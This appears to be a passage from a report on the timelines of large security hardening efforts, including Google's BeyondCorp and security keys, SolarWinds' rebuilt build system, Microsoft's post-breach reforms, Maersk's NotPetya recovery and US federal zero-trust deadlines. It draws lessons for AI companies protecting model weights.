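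Google also removed VPN access gradually. According to *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017), software checked whether each VPN user had needed it in the previous 45 days. Users who had not needed it received 30 days' notice, then a reminder a week before they lost access. The proxy was serving about 12 million refusal pages a day, and even an expert could need several minutes to find the cause of one, so the team also built a website that explained why the proxy had refused a request.

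### The slow steps

Moving computers was one of the faster parts. Once browser-based applications were behind the proxy, Google turned on the automatic process for checking and moving computers, and more than half of the company's computers moved within a year. The preparation had taken much longer. Peck and colleagues write that the 802.1x layer took "years" to deploy fully, and that "several more years" passed before trust tiers could determine which network a computer joined.

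The 802.1x layer was slow to deploy because it touched every computer and every office. Google needed a new system for issuing certificates, separate installation tools for each operating system, and new settings on its network switches. The trust tiers depended on the inventory, and Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatched records for a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or thousands of employees out of applications they needed.

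The share of computers moved in such a project would probably have stayed low for years and then jumped suddenly. A manager who judged the project by that share would have underestimated what the company had already gained, because some of the preparation improved security by itself. For example, as the inventory became more accurate, a larger share of Google's computers had the latest security patches.

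### Security keys

Google was quicker to introduce security keys for staff logins. A security key is a small device, usually plugged into a USB port, that the user touches to confirm a login. It replaces the one-time codes that many companies require in addition to a password. An attacker running a phishing site, meaning a fake login page, can collect a code and immediately enter it on the real site. This doesn't work with a security key, because the browser passes the site's address to the key, and the key uses only a credential made for that site. The fake page has a different address, so the attacker receives nothing that works on the real one.

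*Security Keys*, a 2016 paper by Lang, Czeskis and other Google engineers, describes a two-year deployment, first to more than 50,000 employees and later to the public. Its chart of the internal rollout runs from July 2014 to late 2015, by which time the vast majority of staff had switched to keys. Employees got about two keys each, one for every computer they used. Logging in became faster, and support staff estimated that the change saved them thousands of hours a year. During the period studied, 3 percent of logins with codes failed, compared with none of those with keys. Most security upgrades give users more to do, so saving them time probably helped this one spread.

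Google made the keys compulsory in early 2017, about two and a half years after the chart begins. In July 2018, it told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that its more than 85,000 employees had had "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since then. According to the site, staff had relied on codes from a phone app before 2017. But Lang and colleagues say that the main source of codes was a USB device and that most staff had already stopped using codes by the end of 2015. Google therefore seems to have ended the remaining exceptions in 2017, when most staff were already protected.

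The phishing record is impressive, but it covers only about a year and a half, with no figure for the years before. Lang and colleagues considered the security benefit hard to quantify because it consists of attacks that did not succeed. Sophos News' *Google hasn’t suffered an employee phishing compromise in over a year* (2018) points out that attackers may still have stolen passwords they could not use. Security keys also would not have prevented the first step of Aurora, which exploited a browser flaw and did not require a password. Once malware is running on a computer, it can act through sessions the user has already opened. The keys closed one common way in, which took less than a quarter of the time Google spent on its network.

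### The long tail

Ward and Beyer predicted in 2014 that some work would take a long time to move. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) described what had happened to that work. According to a summary of the article, the last 20 percent of the migration was the difficult part and took a disproportionate share of the effort.

Most of the difficult programs came from outside companies. Some could not present a computer's certificate to the proxy, and others needed direct connections to many servers or recognized users only by their network address. Hardware engineers used software that depended on shared network drives. For some teams, going through the proxy made connections too slow. A few programs had no official support and had worked only because the old network was so permissive. The remaining work included parts of Google's financial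 operations and physical security, which a spy might value more than an ordinary employee's laptop.

Google handled these cases with exceptions. Full-time employees could grant themselves permission to stay on the old network by choosing an incompatible task from a list, while contractors had to ask through a manager. Google also let everyone on the new network use printers, open direct remote sessions between machines, and reach the chat servers that engineers use in emergencies. These general exceptions lasted much longer than planned, partly because so many people used them that no single executive was responsible for ending them.

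Osborn and colleagues wrote in 2016 that every exception had an owner and an expiry date enforced by software. Gonçalves and colleagues list expiry dates among the lessons Google learned, which suggests that many exceptions did not have them. The two papers may describe different kinds of exception, since the earlier one concerns services and the later one mostly users. Even so, the controls described in 2016 did not keep the problem small.

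The number of exempt computers grew for a time. After the first large moves succeeded, managers lost interest, the remaining work lacked funding, and Google shut down the analysis system that had shown who was using what. The exempt groups ranged from dozens to thousands of people, and the BeyondCorp team understood their needs less and less. Each exempt computer was still on a network where an intruder could move around much as the Aurora attackers had.

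The old network existed only inside the offices, so the COVID-19 pandemic forced many teams to move their difficult work to the VPN during 2020 and 2021. Google removed these teams' access to the old network and required them to keep using the VPN after they returned to the office. The VPN still trusted computers for being on a particular network, so it fell short of BeyondCorp's goal, but it let Google see and limit which connections each group used. As a more permanent fix, engineers built a VPN that connected each user only to an approved list of servers. They also moved printing to an outside cloud service and gave remote sessions their own proxy. In June 2023, Google was still moving the last users off the ordinary VPN.

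Judging by the pandemic episode, much of the delay in moving the last users seems to have come from weak pressure and a lack of staff, as well as technical problems. Some of these users had been exempt for years, but they moved within about two years once they could no longer stay as they were. The solution they moved to was a compromise that left some of the original problems in place.

### Reasons to expect other companies to be slower or faster

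Google had advantages that few companies share. It preferred browser-based software, which suited the access proxy. A company that relies on purchased desktop programs would run into the kind of difficult cases in Google's long tail much earlier in its migration. Google also made its own browser, login system and many of its internal tools, so its engineers could change either one when two of them did not work together. It had money and support from senior management as well. Google's *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online* describes a "complete overhaul" of security after Aurora, with billions of dollars of new investment and thousands of experts.

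Akamai, which delivers web content for other businesses, is a partial comparison. The same attackers got into its systems through an administrator's account that could log in to anything. Ellis (2019), its security chief at the time, wrote in *9 Years After* that the company had spent nine years moving toward a design similar to Google's and was still not done. This is one executive's account, but it suggests that Google's pace was not unusually slow.

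Companies that start now have some advantages. Google and Akamai had to invent much of what they used, whereas a newcomer can read their papers and buy commercial products. It can also avoid some of their mistakes. Akamai decided that 802.1x was the wrong approach for its office network and planned to discard most of that work. Google had spent years on the same layer, so a company that could do without it might finish much sooner. A young AI company may also have fewer old programs than Google had, though it may not know exactly which ones it has.

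The strongest reason to think an emergency effort could go faster is that Google chose not to disrupt its staff. It simulated each change, waited for weeks of results without problems, let people postpone, and granted exceptions freely. It also had no outside deadline, unlike the US agencies whose zero-trust programs were later given one by the government. A company that expected an attempt to steal its model weights could skip the trials, move everyone in a week, and let some teams stop working until engineers fixed their tools. The time saved is uncertain, because the trials took about two months per computer while the whole program took more than a decade. Most of the savings would have to come from the preparation and the final stage, where extra staff and firmer orders might help a great deal.

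Rushing would also be risky because a new access system that fails can lock out the people who have to repair it. Google planned for this by letting a very small group of maintainers restore an earlier, working state of the inventory. A company without such a plan could shut down its own research for days.

It is also hard to say how much the effort improved Google's security. The BeyondCorp papers report support requests, migrated computers and working methods, but none measures how much harder Google became to break into. Nearly all the evidence comes from Google, which sells products based on the same design. The case is therefore much better evidence about how long such a migration takes than about whether it would stop a determined state. RAND's requirements for SL4 include a mature zero-trust system and much more, including special hardware that was never part of BeyondCorp.

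Some of the slowest work at Google was correcting the inventory, installing certificates and running the traffic monitor in logging mode, all of which engineers could do with almost no inconvenience to staff. An AI company could do the same work before any event forces it to tighten security. This would take some engineers' time, but the company would then know which teams would lose their tools if it had to switch to the new rules overnight.

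## Microsoft, SolarWinds and Maersk after major attacks

Google's engineers chose to publish their work, but Microsoft, the American software maker SolarWinds and the Danish shipping company Maersk had to explain their responses because the attacks on them caused so much public damage. All three did something useful within days or weeks. Their larger reforms took much longer, and Microsoft's latest is still unfinished.

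| Company and starting point | Days or weeks | Months | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, from Bill Gates's security memo of January 2002 | Training for thousands of engineers | Two-month halt to Windows development | Permanent development process after 2 years; first Windows built wholly under it after about 5 |
| Maersk, from the attack of June 2017 | Most of the network restored in about 10 days | Remaining software rebuilt in about 2 months | Later security upgrades |
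| SolarWinds, from discovery in December 2020 | Clean version of its product | Published security plan | New build system after 1½ years |
| Microsoft, from the report of an intrusion in June 2023 | Stolen key revoked and related flaw fixed within 17 days | Company-wide reform announced after 5 months | 3 reform objectives at target after 3 years |

Records like these exist only for public failures, and the companies wrote most of them. These cases could therefore overstate or understate how quickly other organizations can improve. A company that suffers a public disaster may have been more careless than its peers and so have more to repair, but it also works under pressure from customers and governments that a company acting on a warning would not feel. The trigger in a harden-on-trigger plan may be only a worrying test result, with no victims or publicity. Companies that improved quietly,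 or found an intruder and told nobody, are missing from the records.

### SolarWinds and the poisoned update

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organizations use to manage their networks. The attackers compromised the company's build system, the machines that turn source code into the finished program. According to Krebs on Security (2021), they first got into the company's development environment on September 4, 2019, and an Orion update carried their test code to customers that October. TechTarget reported that the tests continued through November. Orion releases contained a working backdoor, named Sunburst, from February 20, 2020, and the attackers removed it from the build environment in June, according to SolarWinds. Researchers made the attack public on December 13, 2020, more than 15 months after the first known access. In May 2021, the company's chief executive said investigators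 had found signs of reconnaissance from January 2019.

The attackers planted a program, which CrowdStrike named Sunspot, that waited for a SolarWinds build machine to start assembling Orion. Sunspot then replaced one source file with a version containing the Sunburst backdoor, as Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) describes. After the build it restored the original file, so a programmer who opened it later would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the program with its digital certificate and distributed it as an ordinary update. On a customer's network, Sunburst waited up to two weeks before contacting the attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed a compromised version. Installing updates promptly, which was the right response to Heartbleed, exposed these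 customers to the attack.

SolarWinds released a clean version of Orion within days of the discovery. It hired Christopher Krebs, a former director of CISA, and Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, according to a news article reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list. By the end of December it had spent $3.5 million on its response, according to *SolarWinds' News Timeline* (2021).

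On January 7, 2021, SolarWinds published a plan that included a new build environment with several independent pipelines. The company presented the resulting Next-Generation Build System in June 2022. The system builds each release in parallel in separate environments and compares the results, so an intruder would have to make the same change in every environment to avoid a mismatch. SolarWinds also creates build machines when it needs them and destroys them afterward, so a program like Sunspot can't remain on one between builds.

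SolarWinds took about 17 months to go from planning its redesigned build system to announcing it in June 2022. The redesign is a useful comparison for protecting model weights because a build system, unlike Google's whole office network, is a limited set of machines with a fairly clear boundary. SolarWinds' survival arguably depended on the redesign. A leading AI company has far more money and engineers than SolarWinds had and might finish sooner. Parts of the new system were probably working before the announcement, so 17 months is closer to an upper estimate for this one protection.

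### The Windows security push of 2002

Microsoft once tried the more drastic approach of stopping its engineers' normal work. In 2001, the Code Red worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself, infected more than 300,000 computers in two weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*. In January 2002, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told all staff to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. On February 1, a Microsoft executive announced a month-long moratorium on new coding, according to Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014).

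Microsoft's halt to Windows development lasted two months. Neowin's *Microsoft briefly stopped Windows development in February 2002 to focus on security* describes how engineers filled a 950-seat room twice a day for five days to learn how to anticipate attacks, review code and test it by trying to break in. They then searched millions of lines of Windows code for flaws. Olavsrud (2002), in *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*, reported that more than 8,500 engineers took part and that the effort had cost over $100 million by July. Other accounts give figures of 7,000 or 9,000 staff. A Microsoft interviewee told DevX that other product teams held similar halts of one to two months each, staggered between March and June or July.

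Customers had to wait longer for the benefits. The first major product released after the push was Windows Server 2003, in April 2003. It was already in testing when the push began, so engineers could repair its code but had little chance to reconsider its design. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, call this timing a historical accident, although they came to think that a late review was good practice. Microsoft's leaders approved a permanent version of the process about two years after the push, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. Vista, the first full version of Windows built under that process from the start, came some five years after Gates's memo, as Datamation noted.

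People disagree about whether the push worked. Lipner and Howard, who both worked at Microsoft, report that outsiders found fewer and less severe flaws in Windows Server 2003 than in earlier versions. USENIX's *Musings* (2020), an editorial in a computing magazine, says "It didn't work," since customers still had to install patches frequently. Both can be right, because a product can have fewer flaws than its predecessor and still need monthly patches.

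An AI company that expected an attack could halt work as Microsoft did. Microsoft's halt lasted two months, twice as long as planned, but that is still short compared with the other reforms here. However, the halt improved the software that Microsoft sold, and thousands of people can review code at the same time. It did little for the company's own network, where the next two attacks took place.

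### The stolen signing key

The most useful document about any of these companies is an outside investigation, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of US officials and private experts, questioned Microsoft and its competitors to find out how a Chinese group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals in May and June 2023. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

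The attackers had stolen a Microsoft signing key. When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the mail server checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens for any user the key covers. The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let the attackers use it to open business and government mailboxes too.

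The State Department noticed unusual activity on June 15, 2023, because it had paid Microsoft for extra logs and written its own alarm to analyze them. It told Microsoft the next day. By July 3, Microsoft had revoked the key, changed how its mail service accepted tokens, fixed the flaw and replaced its other signing keys. The intruders almost immediately turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that revoking the key had shut them out.

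The weaknesses behind the attack long predated it. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. Its login system for businesses replaced signing keys automatically, and the company had planned but not yet made the same change to its consumer system, which was more than 20 years old. Staff replaced the consumer keys by hand until 2021, then stopped after a replacement contributed to a major cloud outage. Microsoft had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active.

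The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It noted that researchers link Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, the 2009 attack on Google. Other large cloud providers had redesigned their identity systems with such attacks in mind. Microsoft had known about the same threat for 14 years without finishing comparable work, so deciding to start took longer than any other part of its response.

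The Board also found that Microsoft's account of the theft was unreliable. In September 2023, the company wrote in a post that the attackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a snapshot of memory saved when a program fails. It soon realized that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and told the Board so in November. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. By then it had investigated 46 theories and still didn't know how the key had left its systems.

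### Executives' email

Microsoft announced a company-wide reform, the Secure Future Initiative, at the beginning of November 2023. Later that month, the SVR tried a few common passwords on many accounts, a technique called password spraying, and got into Microsoft's corporate network through an old test account. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) describes how the attackers moved from that account to an old test application with high privileges, and used it to give themselves access to employees' mailboxes, including those of senior executives. Microsoft detected them on January 12, 2024, about six weeks after they got in.

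The old account did not require multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. Under company policy, a team creating the same account in 2024 would have had to turn it on. Microsoft had the right rule but had not applied it to all its older systems. In its first public statement, Microsoft (2024) promised to "act immediately" to bring its old systems up to current standards, even where that disrupted its business. This was a harden-on-trigger commitment by one of the richest companies in the world, and Microsoft has published figures on what followed.

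### The Secure Future Initiative

In May 2024, Microsoft's *Security above all else* expanded the initiative and set goals, many of them at 100 percent. Senior executives began reviewing progress every week, and part of their pay now depended on it. The company has since published updates titled *Securing our future* in September 2024, April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. The table combines them with Microsoft's online list of objectives. A dash means these sources give no comparable figure.

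| Measure | Goal | Sept. 2024 | April 2025 | Nov. 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | 100% | – | 92% of staff accounts | 99.6% of staff and devices | 99.97% of user-device pairs |
| Login tokens checked by standard software | 100% of applications | 73% | 90% | 94% | – |
| Production infrastructure tracked centrally | 100% | – | 97% | 98% | – |
| Production build pipelines using approved templates | 100% | 85% (commercial cloud) | – | Nearly all | – |
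| Cloud resources moved off an old management system | All | – | 88% | 98% | – |
| Credentials isolated between internal zones | 100% | – | 94% | 98% | 98.7% |
| Services using the standard log format | All | – | – | 72% | – |
| Cloud flaws fixed within a shortened deadline | Not stated | – | 73% | 72% | – |
| Objectives at target | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Objectives nearing completion | – | – | 5 | 5 | 3 |
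| Objectives with significant progress | – | – | 11 | 12 | 12 |

Microsoft was quick to delete what it didn't need or what fell below its standards. It had removed 730,000 unused or substandard applications by May 2024 and 5.75 million inactive tenants, which are separate compartments in its cloud, by that September. Migrations moved fast at first and then slowed. The share of login tokens checked by standard software rose from 73 percent in September 2024 to 90 percent in April 2025 and 94 percent in November 2025. The goal for this measure covers applications rather than tokens, so a few heavily used applications could account for most of the tokens while many small ones remain unconverted.

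Signing keys are the best test of Microsoft's speed, since attackers had just shown how dangerous a stolen key could be. Microsoft revoked the stolen key within days. In September 2024, 15 months after the attack, it reported that it now stored its login signing keys in dedicated hardware and replaced them automatically. It then began moving the machines that sign tokens to confidential computing, one of RAND's measures for SL4. By November 2025, it had moved about 95 percent of the signing machines for its business login system. Microsoft therefore needed more than two years to rebuild most of a small, critical system, even with its leadership's full attention.

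The number of objectives at or near completion rose only from five to six between April 2025 and July 2026. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) doesn't repeat the earlier total of 28. If that total still applies, Microsoft had reached about one in nine of its objectives 26 months after setting them.

More staff would probably not have helped much. By April 2025, Microsoft had given the initiative the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. That is about 31,000 person-years of work, compared with about 1,400 for the 2002 push. Microsoft calls the initiative the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history, but Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects the claim because the company did not halt development of its main products as it had in 2002. The Board had advised Microsoft to consider postponing new features until it had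 made substantial security improvements. A company that went further and stopped selling new products might finish sooner.

Microsoft chooses the measures, collects the data and decides what counts as significant progress. It also changes its definitions. The three login figures count accounts, then staff and devices, then pairs of users and devices, so part of the rise from 92 to 99.97 percent may come from counting differently. Some changes make progress look slower than it was. The share of cloud flaws fixed on time fell from 73 to 72 percent while Microsoft was extending the program to more flaws. No outside body has repeated the Board's review, and the US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025. Like Google's papers, Microsoft's figures don't measure how much harder the company has become to break into.

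### Maersk's ten days

Maersk's recovery looks like a counterexample. On June 27, 2017, the NotPetya malware spread around the world from a compromised update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It scrambled the contents of every machine it reached, and moved between machines using stolen passwords and Windows flaws that Microsoft had patched in March. Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping line, lost nearly its whole network within hours.

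In January 2018, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 personal computers and 2,500 applications in ten days. He said such work would normally take six months. Meanwhile, employees processed cargo manually, and volume fell by only about 20 percent. The company put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

Maersk restored most of its network in ten days, and some staff worked for nearly two months to rebuild the rest of the software, according to a 2018 account by Andy Greenberg in *Wired*. He writes that NotPetya had wiped the company's domain controllers, the servers that record who its users are and what they may do. Luckily, one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack.

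Restoring a stopped company to its old design is quicker than improving a running one. Nobody at Maersk could use the machines, so staff could wipe them all at once without having to ask, as Google had to, whose work a change would interrupt. They also knew what the finished network should look like, and their applications had already worked together on it. An improved design has to be invented and tested, and it breaks programs that relied on the old one. Maersk's managers also had no reason to divide people between recovery and normal business, because there was hardly any of the latter until the recovery succeeded.

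But restoring the old design also restores its weaknesses. Greenberg reports that Maersk's technical staff had warned before the attack about outdated systems and a network that let malware spread freely, and that a planned security redesign had made little progress. The company introduced multifactor login and finished a delayed upgrade to Windows 10 after the ten-day restoration.

A company that has halted its operations could install a better design almost as quickly, if it had one ready. An AI company could do most of the work before the trigger by testing a secure version of its network and keeping copies of everything needed to install it. When the trigger came, it could accept a shutdown of a week or two to make the switch.

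### What slowed the repairs

Companies often don't know what they own. An intruder might have found a forgotten account, like the one the SVR used, in any of the millions of inactive tenants that Microsoft deleted. Acquisitions give intruders more ways in. According to the Board, Storm-0558 probably infected the laptop of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login without discovering the infection, and the group used that login to enter the corporate network in 2021. A cleanup also has to continue after it succeeds, because staff keep creating new accounts and applications. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* calls the initial cleanup "getting green" and the continuing work "staying green."

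Old systems are slow to fix because other things depend on them and few people want to risk an outage. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys for this reason. The Board also criticized Microsoft's services for using a variety of software to check tokens. This variety made the emergency repair in 2023 harder, since engineers must find and correct each version of a check when every service has its own.

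Customers can add to the problem. Some had asked Microsoft for one place where their programs could find the valid keys for both consumer and business accounts. Microsoft provided it without properly updating the software that was supposed to tell the two kinds of key apart, and that flaw let a consumer key open government mailboxes. Once customers build their own programs around a feature like this, the company can't withdraw it without breaking those programs. An AI company has a similar problem with outside businesses that connect their software to its models, though it can keep those connections away from the machines that store the weights.

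### Repairing a network while an intruder is inside

The intelligence services that attacked Microsoft and SolarWinds watched the companies' staff and adapted to what they did, while NotPetya had no human operator doing this at Maersk. When the SVR broke into Microsoft's mailboxes, it first looked for what the company knew about the SVR. An intruder who can read the repair team's messages knows which ways in the team has found and can prepare others, so defenders have to discuss the repair somewhere the intruder can't see.

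Defenders also have to decide when to act. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre faced this choice during the 2023 intrusion. Disabling the compromised mail systems would stop the theft, but leaving them running would let it study the attackers' methods and check that its fixes worked, while also leaving the attackers a possible way in. Closing routes one at a time is risky because each closure alerts the intruder to switch to the others, but finding them all can take weeks.

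Attackers can use stolen information to continue an attack after it has been detected. In March 2024, eight weeks after detecting the SVR, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the attackers were using passwords and other secrets from stolen emails to try to break into more systems. They had also accessed some of the company's source code, although Microsoft had seen no evidence of this in January. Some types of attack, including password sprays, had increased as much as tenfold in February. Microsoft was therefore setting the goals of its reform while the attack continued.

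To be sure that an intruder has gone, a company must know how they got in and what they took. DomainTools' *Continuous Eruption* reports that the security company Volexity found that the group behind the SolarWinds attack had stayed in some victims' networks "undetected for several years." Microsoft couldn't trace the stolen key partly because it no longer had the necessary logs. The Board recommended that cloud providers keep records of access to such keys for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterward. A company can't create those records later, so if it begins detailed logging only at the trigger, it may spend its warning time strengthening a network that a thief has already entered.

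## US government deadlines for zero trust

Unlike Google and Microsoft, which set their own security goals and reported their own progress, US government agencies work to deadlines set by the White House or Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, and the inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside each department, do most of the checking. Their reports show what agencies had promised to finish by a given date and what they had finished.

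### Two fast responses

In June 2015, the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the government's staff records, disclosed that hackers had broken in. American officials suspected China. The hackers had used a login stolen from a contractor, and the data they took included background-check files on about 21.5 million people. On June 12, Tony Scott, the federal chief information officer, announced a 30-day "cybersecurity sprint." He told civilian agencies to patch critical flaws, give fewer people administrator powers and adopt strong authentication faster. For most staff, strong authentication meant logging in with a government identity card containing a chip, rather than with only a password.

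At the end of July, the White House reported that 72 percent of civilian users were logging in this way, up from 42 percent. Among administrators and other users with special privileges, the share rose from 33 to nearly 75 percent. The starting figures came from the agencies' previous quarterly reports, so some of the increase may have happened before the sprint. Even so, few large organizations have so quickly changed how so many people log in.

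The agencies, however, had started years before the sprint. President George W. Bush ordered a common identity card in 2004, and in 2011 the White House told agencies to require it for access to their networks. By 2015 most employees carried one. The sprint came 11 years into the migration, when the main job left was to make people use equipment they already had. When the sprint ended, more than a quarter of users were still logging in the old way.

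Emergency Directive 21-01 set an even shorter deadline. CISA issued it late on Sunday, December 13, 2020, within hours of the public disclosure of the SolarWinds attack. Civilian agencies running an affected version of Orion had to disconnect it or switch it off immediately, and report by noon on Monday that they had done so. As usual with a pure restriction, agencies lost something useful, in this case their view of their own networks, just when they most needed it. Switching Orion off also didn't remove intruders who had already moved to other machines. The White House later said the attackers had compromised nine agencies, and cleaning up took months.

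### The order and the memo

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on May 12, 2021, in response to the SolarWinds breach. It gave each civilian agency 60 days to write a plan for moving to zero trust and 180 days to adopt multifactor authentication and encrypt its data. An agency that could not meet the 180-day deadline had to explain why in writing. The order also called for better event logs, which let investigators reconstruct what an intruder did, and created the Cyber Safety Review Board, which later investigated Microsoft.

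The detailed goals came in January 2022 in a memo known as M-22-09, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. Agencies had until the end of fiscal year 2024, which was September 30, 2024, to meet them. The goals fell into five areas:

- Identity: staff log in through central systems, using methods that a fake login page cannot defeat.
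- Devices: the agency has a complete inventory of its devices and can detect and respond to attacks on them.
- Networks: the agency encrypts its internal web traffic and its requests to look up internet addresses.
- Applications: the agency tests every application as if it were open to the internet, and makes at least one internal application safely reachable without a VPN.
- Data: the agency sorts its data by sensitivity and monitors access to the sensitive parts.

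This is roughly the program that Google had begun a decade earlier. OMB gave agencies 32 months to meet a list of specific goals, and they could meet them all and still have much of the migration left to do.

### What civilian agencies had finished

In September 2024, shortly before the deadline, federal chief information officer Clare Martorana said the 24 largest agencies were "all in the high 90 percent range" on the initial goals, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies prep for next phase of 'zero trust' cyber upgrades*. Across all agencies, completion had risen from 81 to 87 percent. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, pointed out that she did not define precisely what the percentages measured.

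Some of the progress was real. In May 2024, the White House reported that software for detecting and responding to attacks covered 92 percent of federal computers and similar devices. Agencies moved fastest on identity, devices and networks, where they could buy finished products. Brandy Sanchez, who led CISA's zero-trust work, told Federal News Network that data and applications lagged because there were fewer products for them, and the available ones worked poorly with agencies' other tools.

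GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) examined the zero-trust plans of 22 large civilian agencies and found that only five had fully addressed the guidance by August 2026, almost two years after the deadline. The headline of Bracken (2026), *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, makes this sound worse than it is. GAO assessed plans and paperwork, so an agency's result doesn't show how strong its defenses are.

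OMB had asked agencies to record how far zero trust had progressed on each of their most valuable and sensitive systems. According to Bracken, 13 of the 22 agencies had done so fully, six partly and three not at all. Nine large agencies therefore could not fully account for how well they were protecting the systems a foreign spy would want most. This is hard to reconcile with completion rates in the high nineties, unless those rates measured something much easier. The Department of Health and Human Services had no central plan, and its officials said they were tracking the work separately across its many component agencies.

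Agencies also fell behind on event logging. In August 2021, OMB set out three tiers of logging and gave agencies two years to reach the highest. When GAO checked 23 agencies in August 2023, three had reached the highest tier, three were at the lowest, and 17 had not reached any tier. Missing logs were part of the reason Microsoft could not trace its stolen key.

Agencies have had much longer to finish a program for tracking what is on their networks. The Department of Homeland Security started Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation in 2012. Its tools record the devices on an agency's network, with their software and settings, and send the results to a dashboard that CISA can query. In a survey for GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025), 22 of 23 agencies agreed that the program had reduced their exposure to attack. But 21 of the 23 had not fully installed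 its network-security and data-protection parts, 13 years after the program began. Sixteen had trouble with their hardware inventories, such as the same device appearing twice, which was similar to the trouble Google had. GAO had earlier estimated that the program would cost about $10 billion through 2031.

In December 2024, CISA ordered agencies to adopt secure settings for their cloud software by June 2025, including requiring multifactor authentication and blocking outdated ways of logging in. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that 88 of 102 agencies missed the deadline (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). By February 2026, 78 still had not complied. An agency failed if it lacked a single required setting, so many may have been nearly finished. Even so, this is the most discouraging result because the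 work was the easiest, consisting mostly of changing options in software the agencies already ran.

### The Defense Department's 2027 target

The Defense Department has a separate program and a later deadline. Its October 2022 strategy lists 152 zero-trust activities. Every part of the department must complete 91 of them, the "target level," by September 30, 2027. The other 61 form an advanced level. The activities range from listing users and devices to checking each device before it connects and labeling files by sensitivity. The labels matter because a system that decides each request separately needs information about what the user is requesting. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025) identifies file labeling and identity management as particular difficulties.

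For two years, officials were confident that the program was on track. David McKeown, the department's senior information security officer, said so in May 2023 (Clark, 2023, *Pentagon Cyber Official Provides Progress Update on Zero Trust Strategy Roadmap*). Senior officials repeated this in April 2024 (Joint Base San Antonio, *DOD Cyber Officials Detail Progress on Zero Trust Framework Roadmap*), and DefenseScoop (2024) reported the same view that May.

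The first overall figure was much lower than these statements suggested. In February 2025, the zero-trust office said that the department's 58 components (its military services and agencies) had completed 14 percent of the target-level activities. Colonel Gary Kipe, the office's chief of staff, said the department was "not anywhere close to being done," according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025). The consulting firm KPMG dates the 14 percent to the end of 2024, when about 44 percent of the time between the strategy and the deadline had passed. To finish on time, the components would have to complete activities nearly five times as fast as before.

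There is still some hope of meeting the deadline, because this kind of progress can come in jumps. Google prepared for years, then moved most of its computers quickly. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the Defense Department's networks, has built a shared package for the department called Thunderdome. By January 2025, it covered 85 of the 91 activities, so a component that adopts it could complete dozens of them within a short time. However, DISA did not expect the package to be fully operational until fiscal 2027, the year of the deadline.

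The DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance* (2025), by the department's inspector general, shows how the work got held up at the planning stage. Components had until October 21, 2023, to submit plans. The auditors examined 11 of the 45 plans and found that seven were complete and on time. The other four components had these problems:

- The Defense Finance and Accounting Service left out required parts because it was waiting to learn what Thunderdome would offer.
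- The Defense Media Activity, which produces the department's news and broadcasts, could not say what equipment it needed because it did not know what it already had.
- The National Guard Bureau thought the Army's and Air Force's plans would cover its systems. Its own plan arrived 107 days late and contained none of the required elements.
- The Defense Legal Services Agency was also waiting for information from DISA. It reported submitting a plan in December 2024, more than 13 months after the original deadline.

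The auditors chose the 11 to represent a range of components, so the failure rate in that group, four in 11, is not a reliable estimate for the other 34. The National Guard Bureau disputed part of the finding, saying it had received conflicting guidance.

Weapons and industrial equipment were further behind. Congress had asked for zero-trust policies covering them by September 2022, but the department had not finished these when the auditors checked in November 2024. The head of the zero-trust office reasonably explained that zero trust requires repeated checks, and a check that delays a weapon by a moment could make it miss. The department promised a policy for industrial equipment by December 2025 and policies for infrastructure and weapons by December 2026, more than four years after the original deadline.

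A separate review, GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), covered 24 large business systems, such as those for payroll and health care. Four had no plan for reaching zero trust by the 2027 deadline. Seven of the 24 had reported schedule delays, for any reason, since January 2023. The median delay among those seven was 15 months, and a system that slips that much between now and the deadline will miss it.

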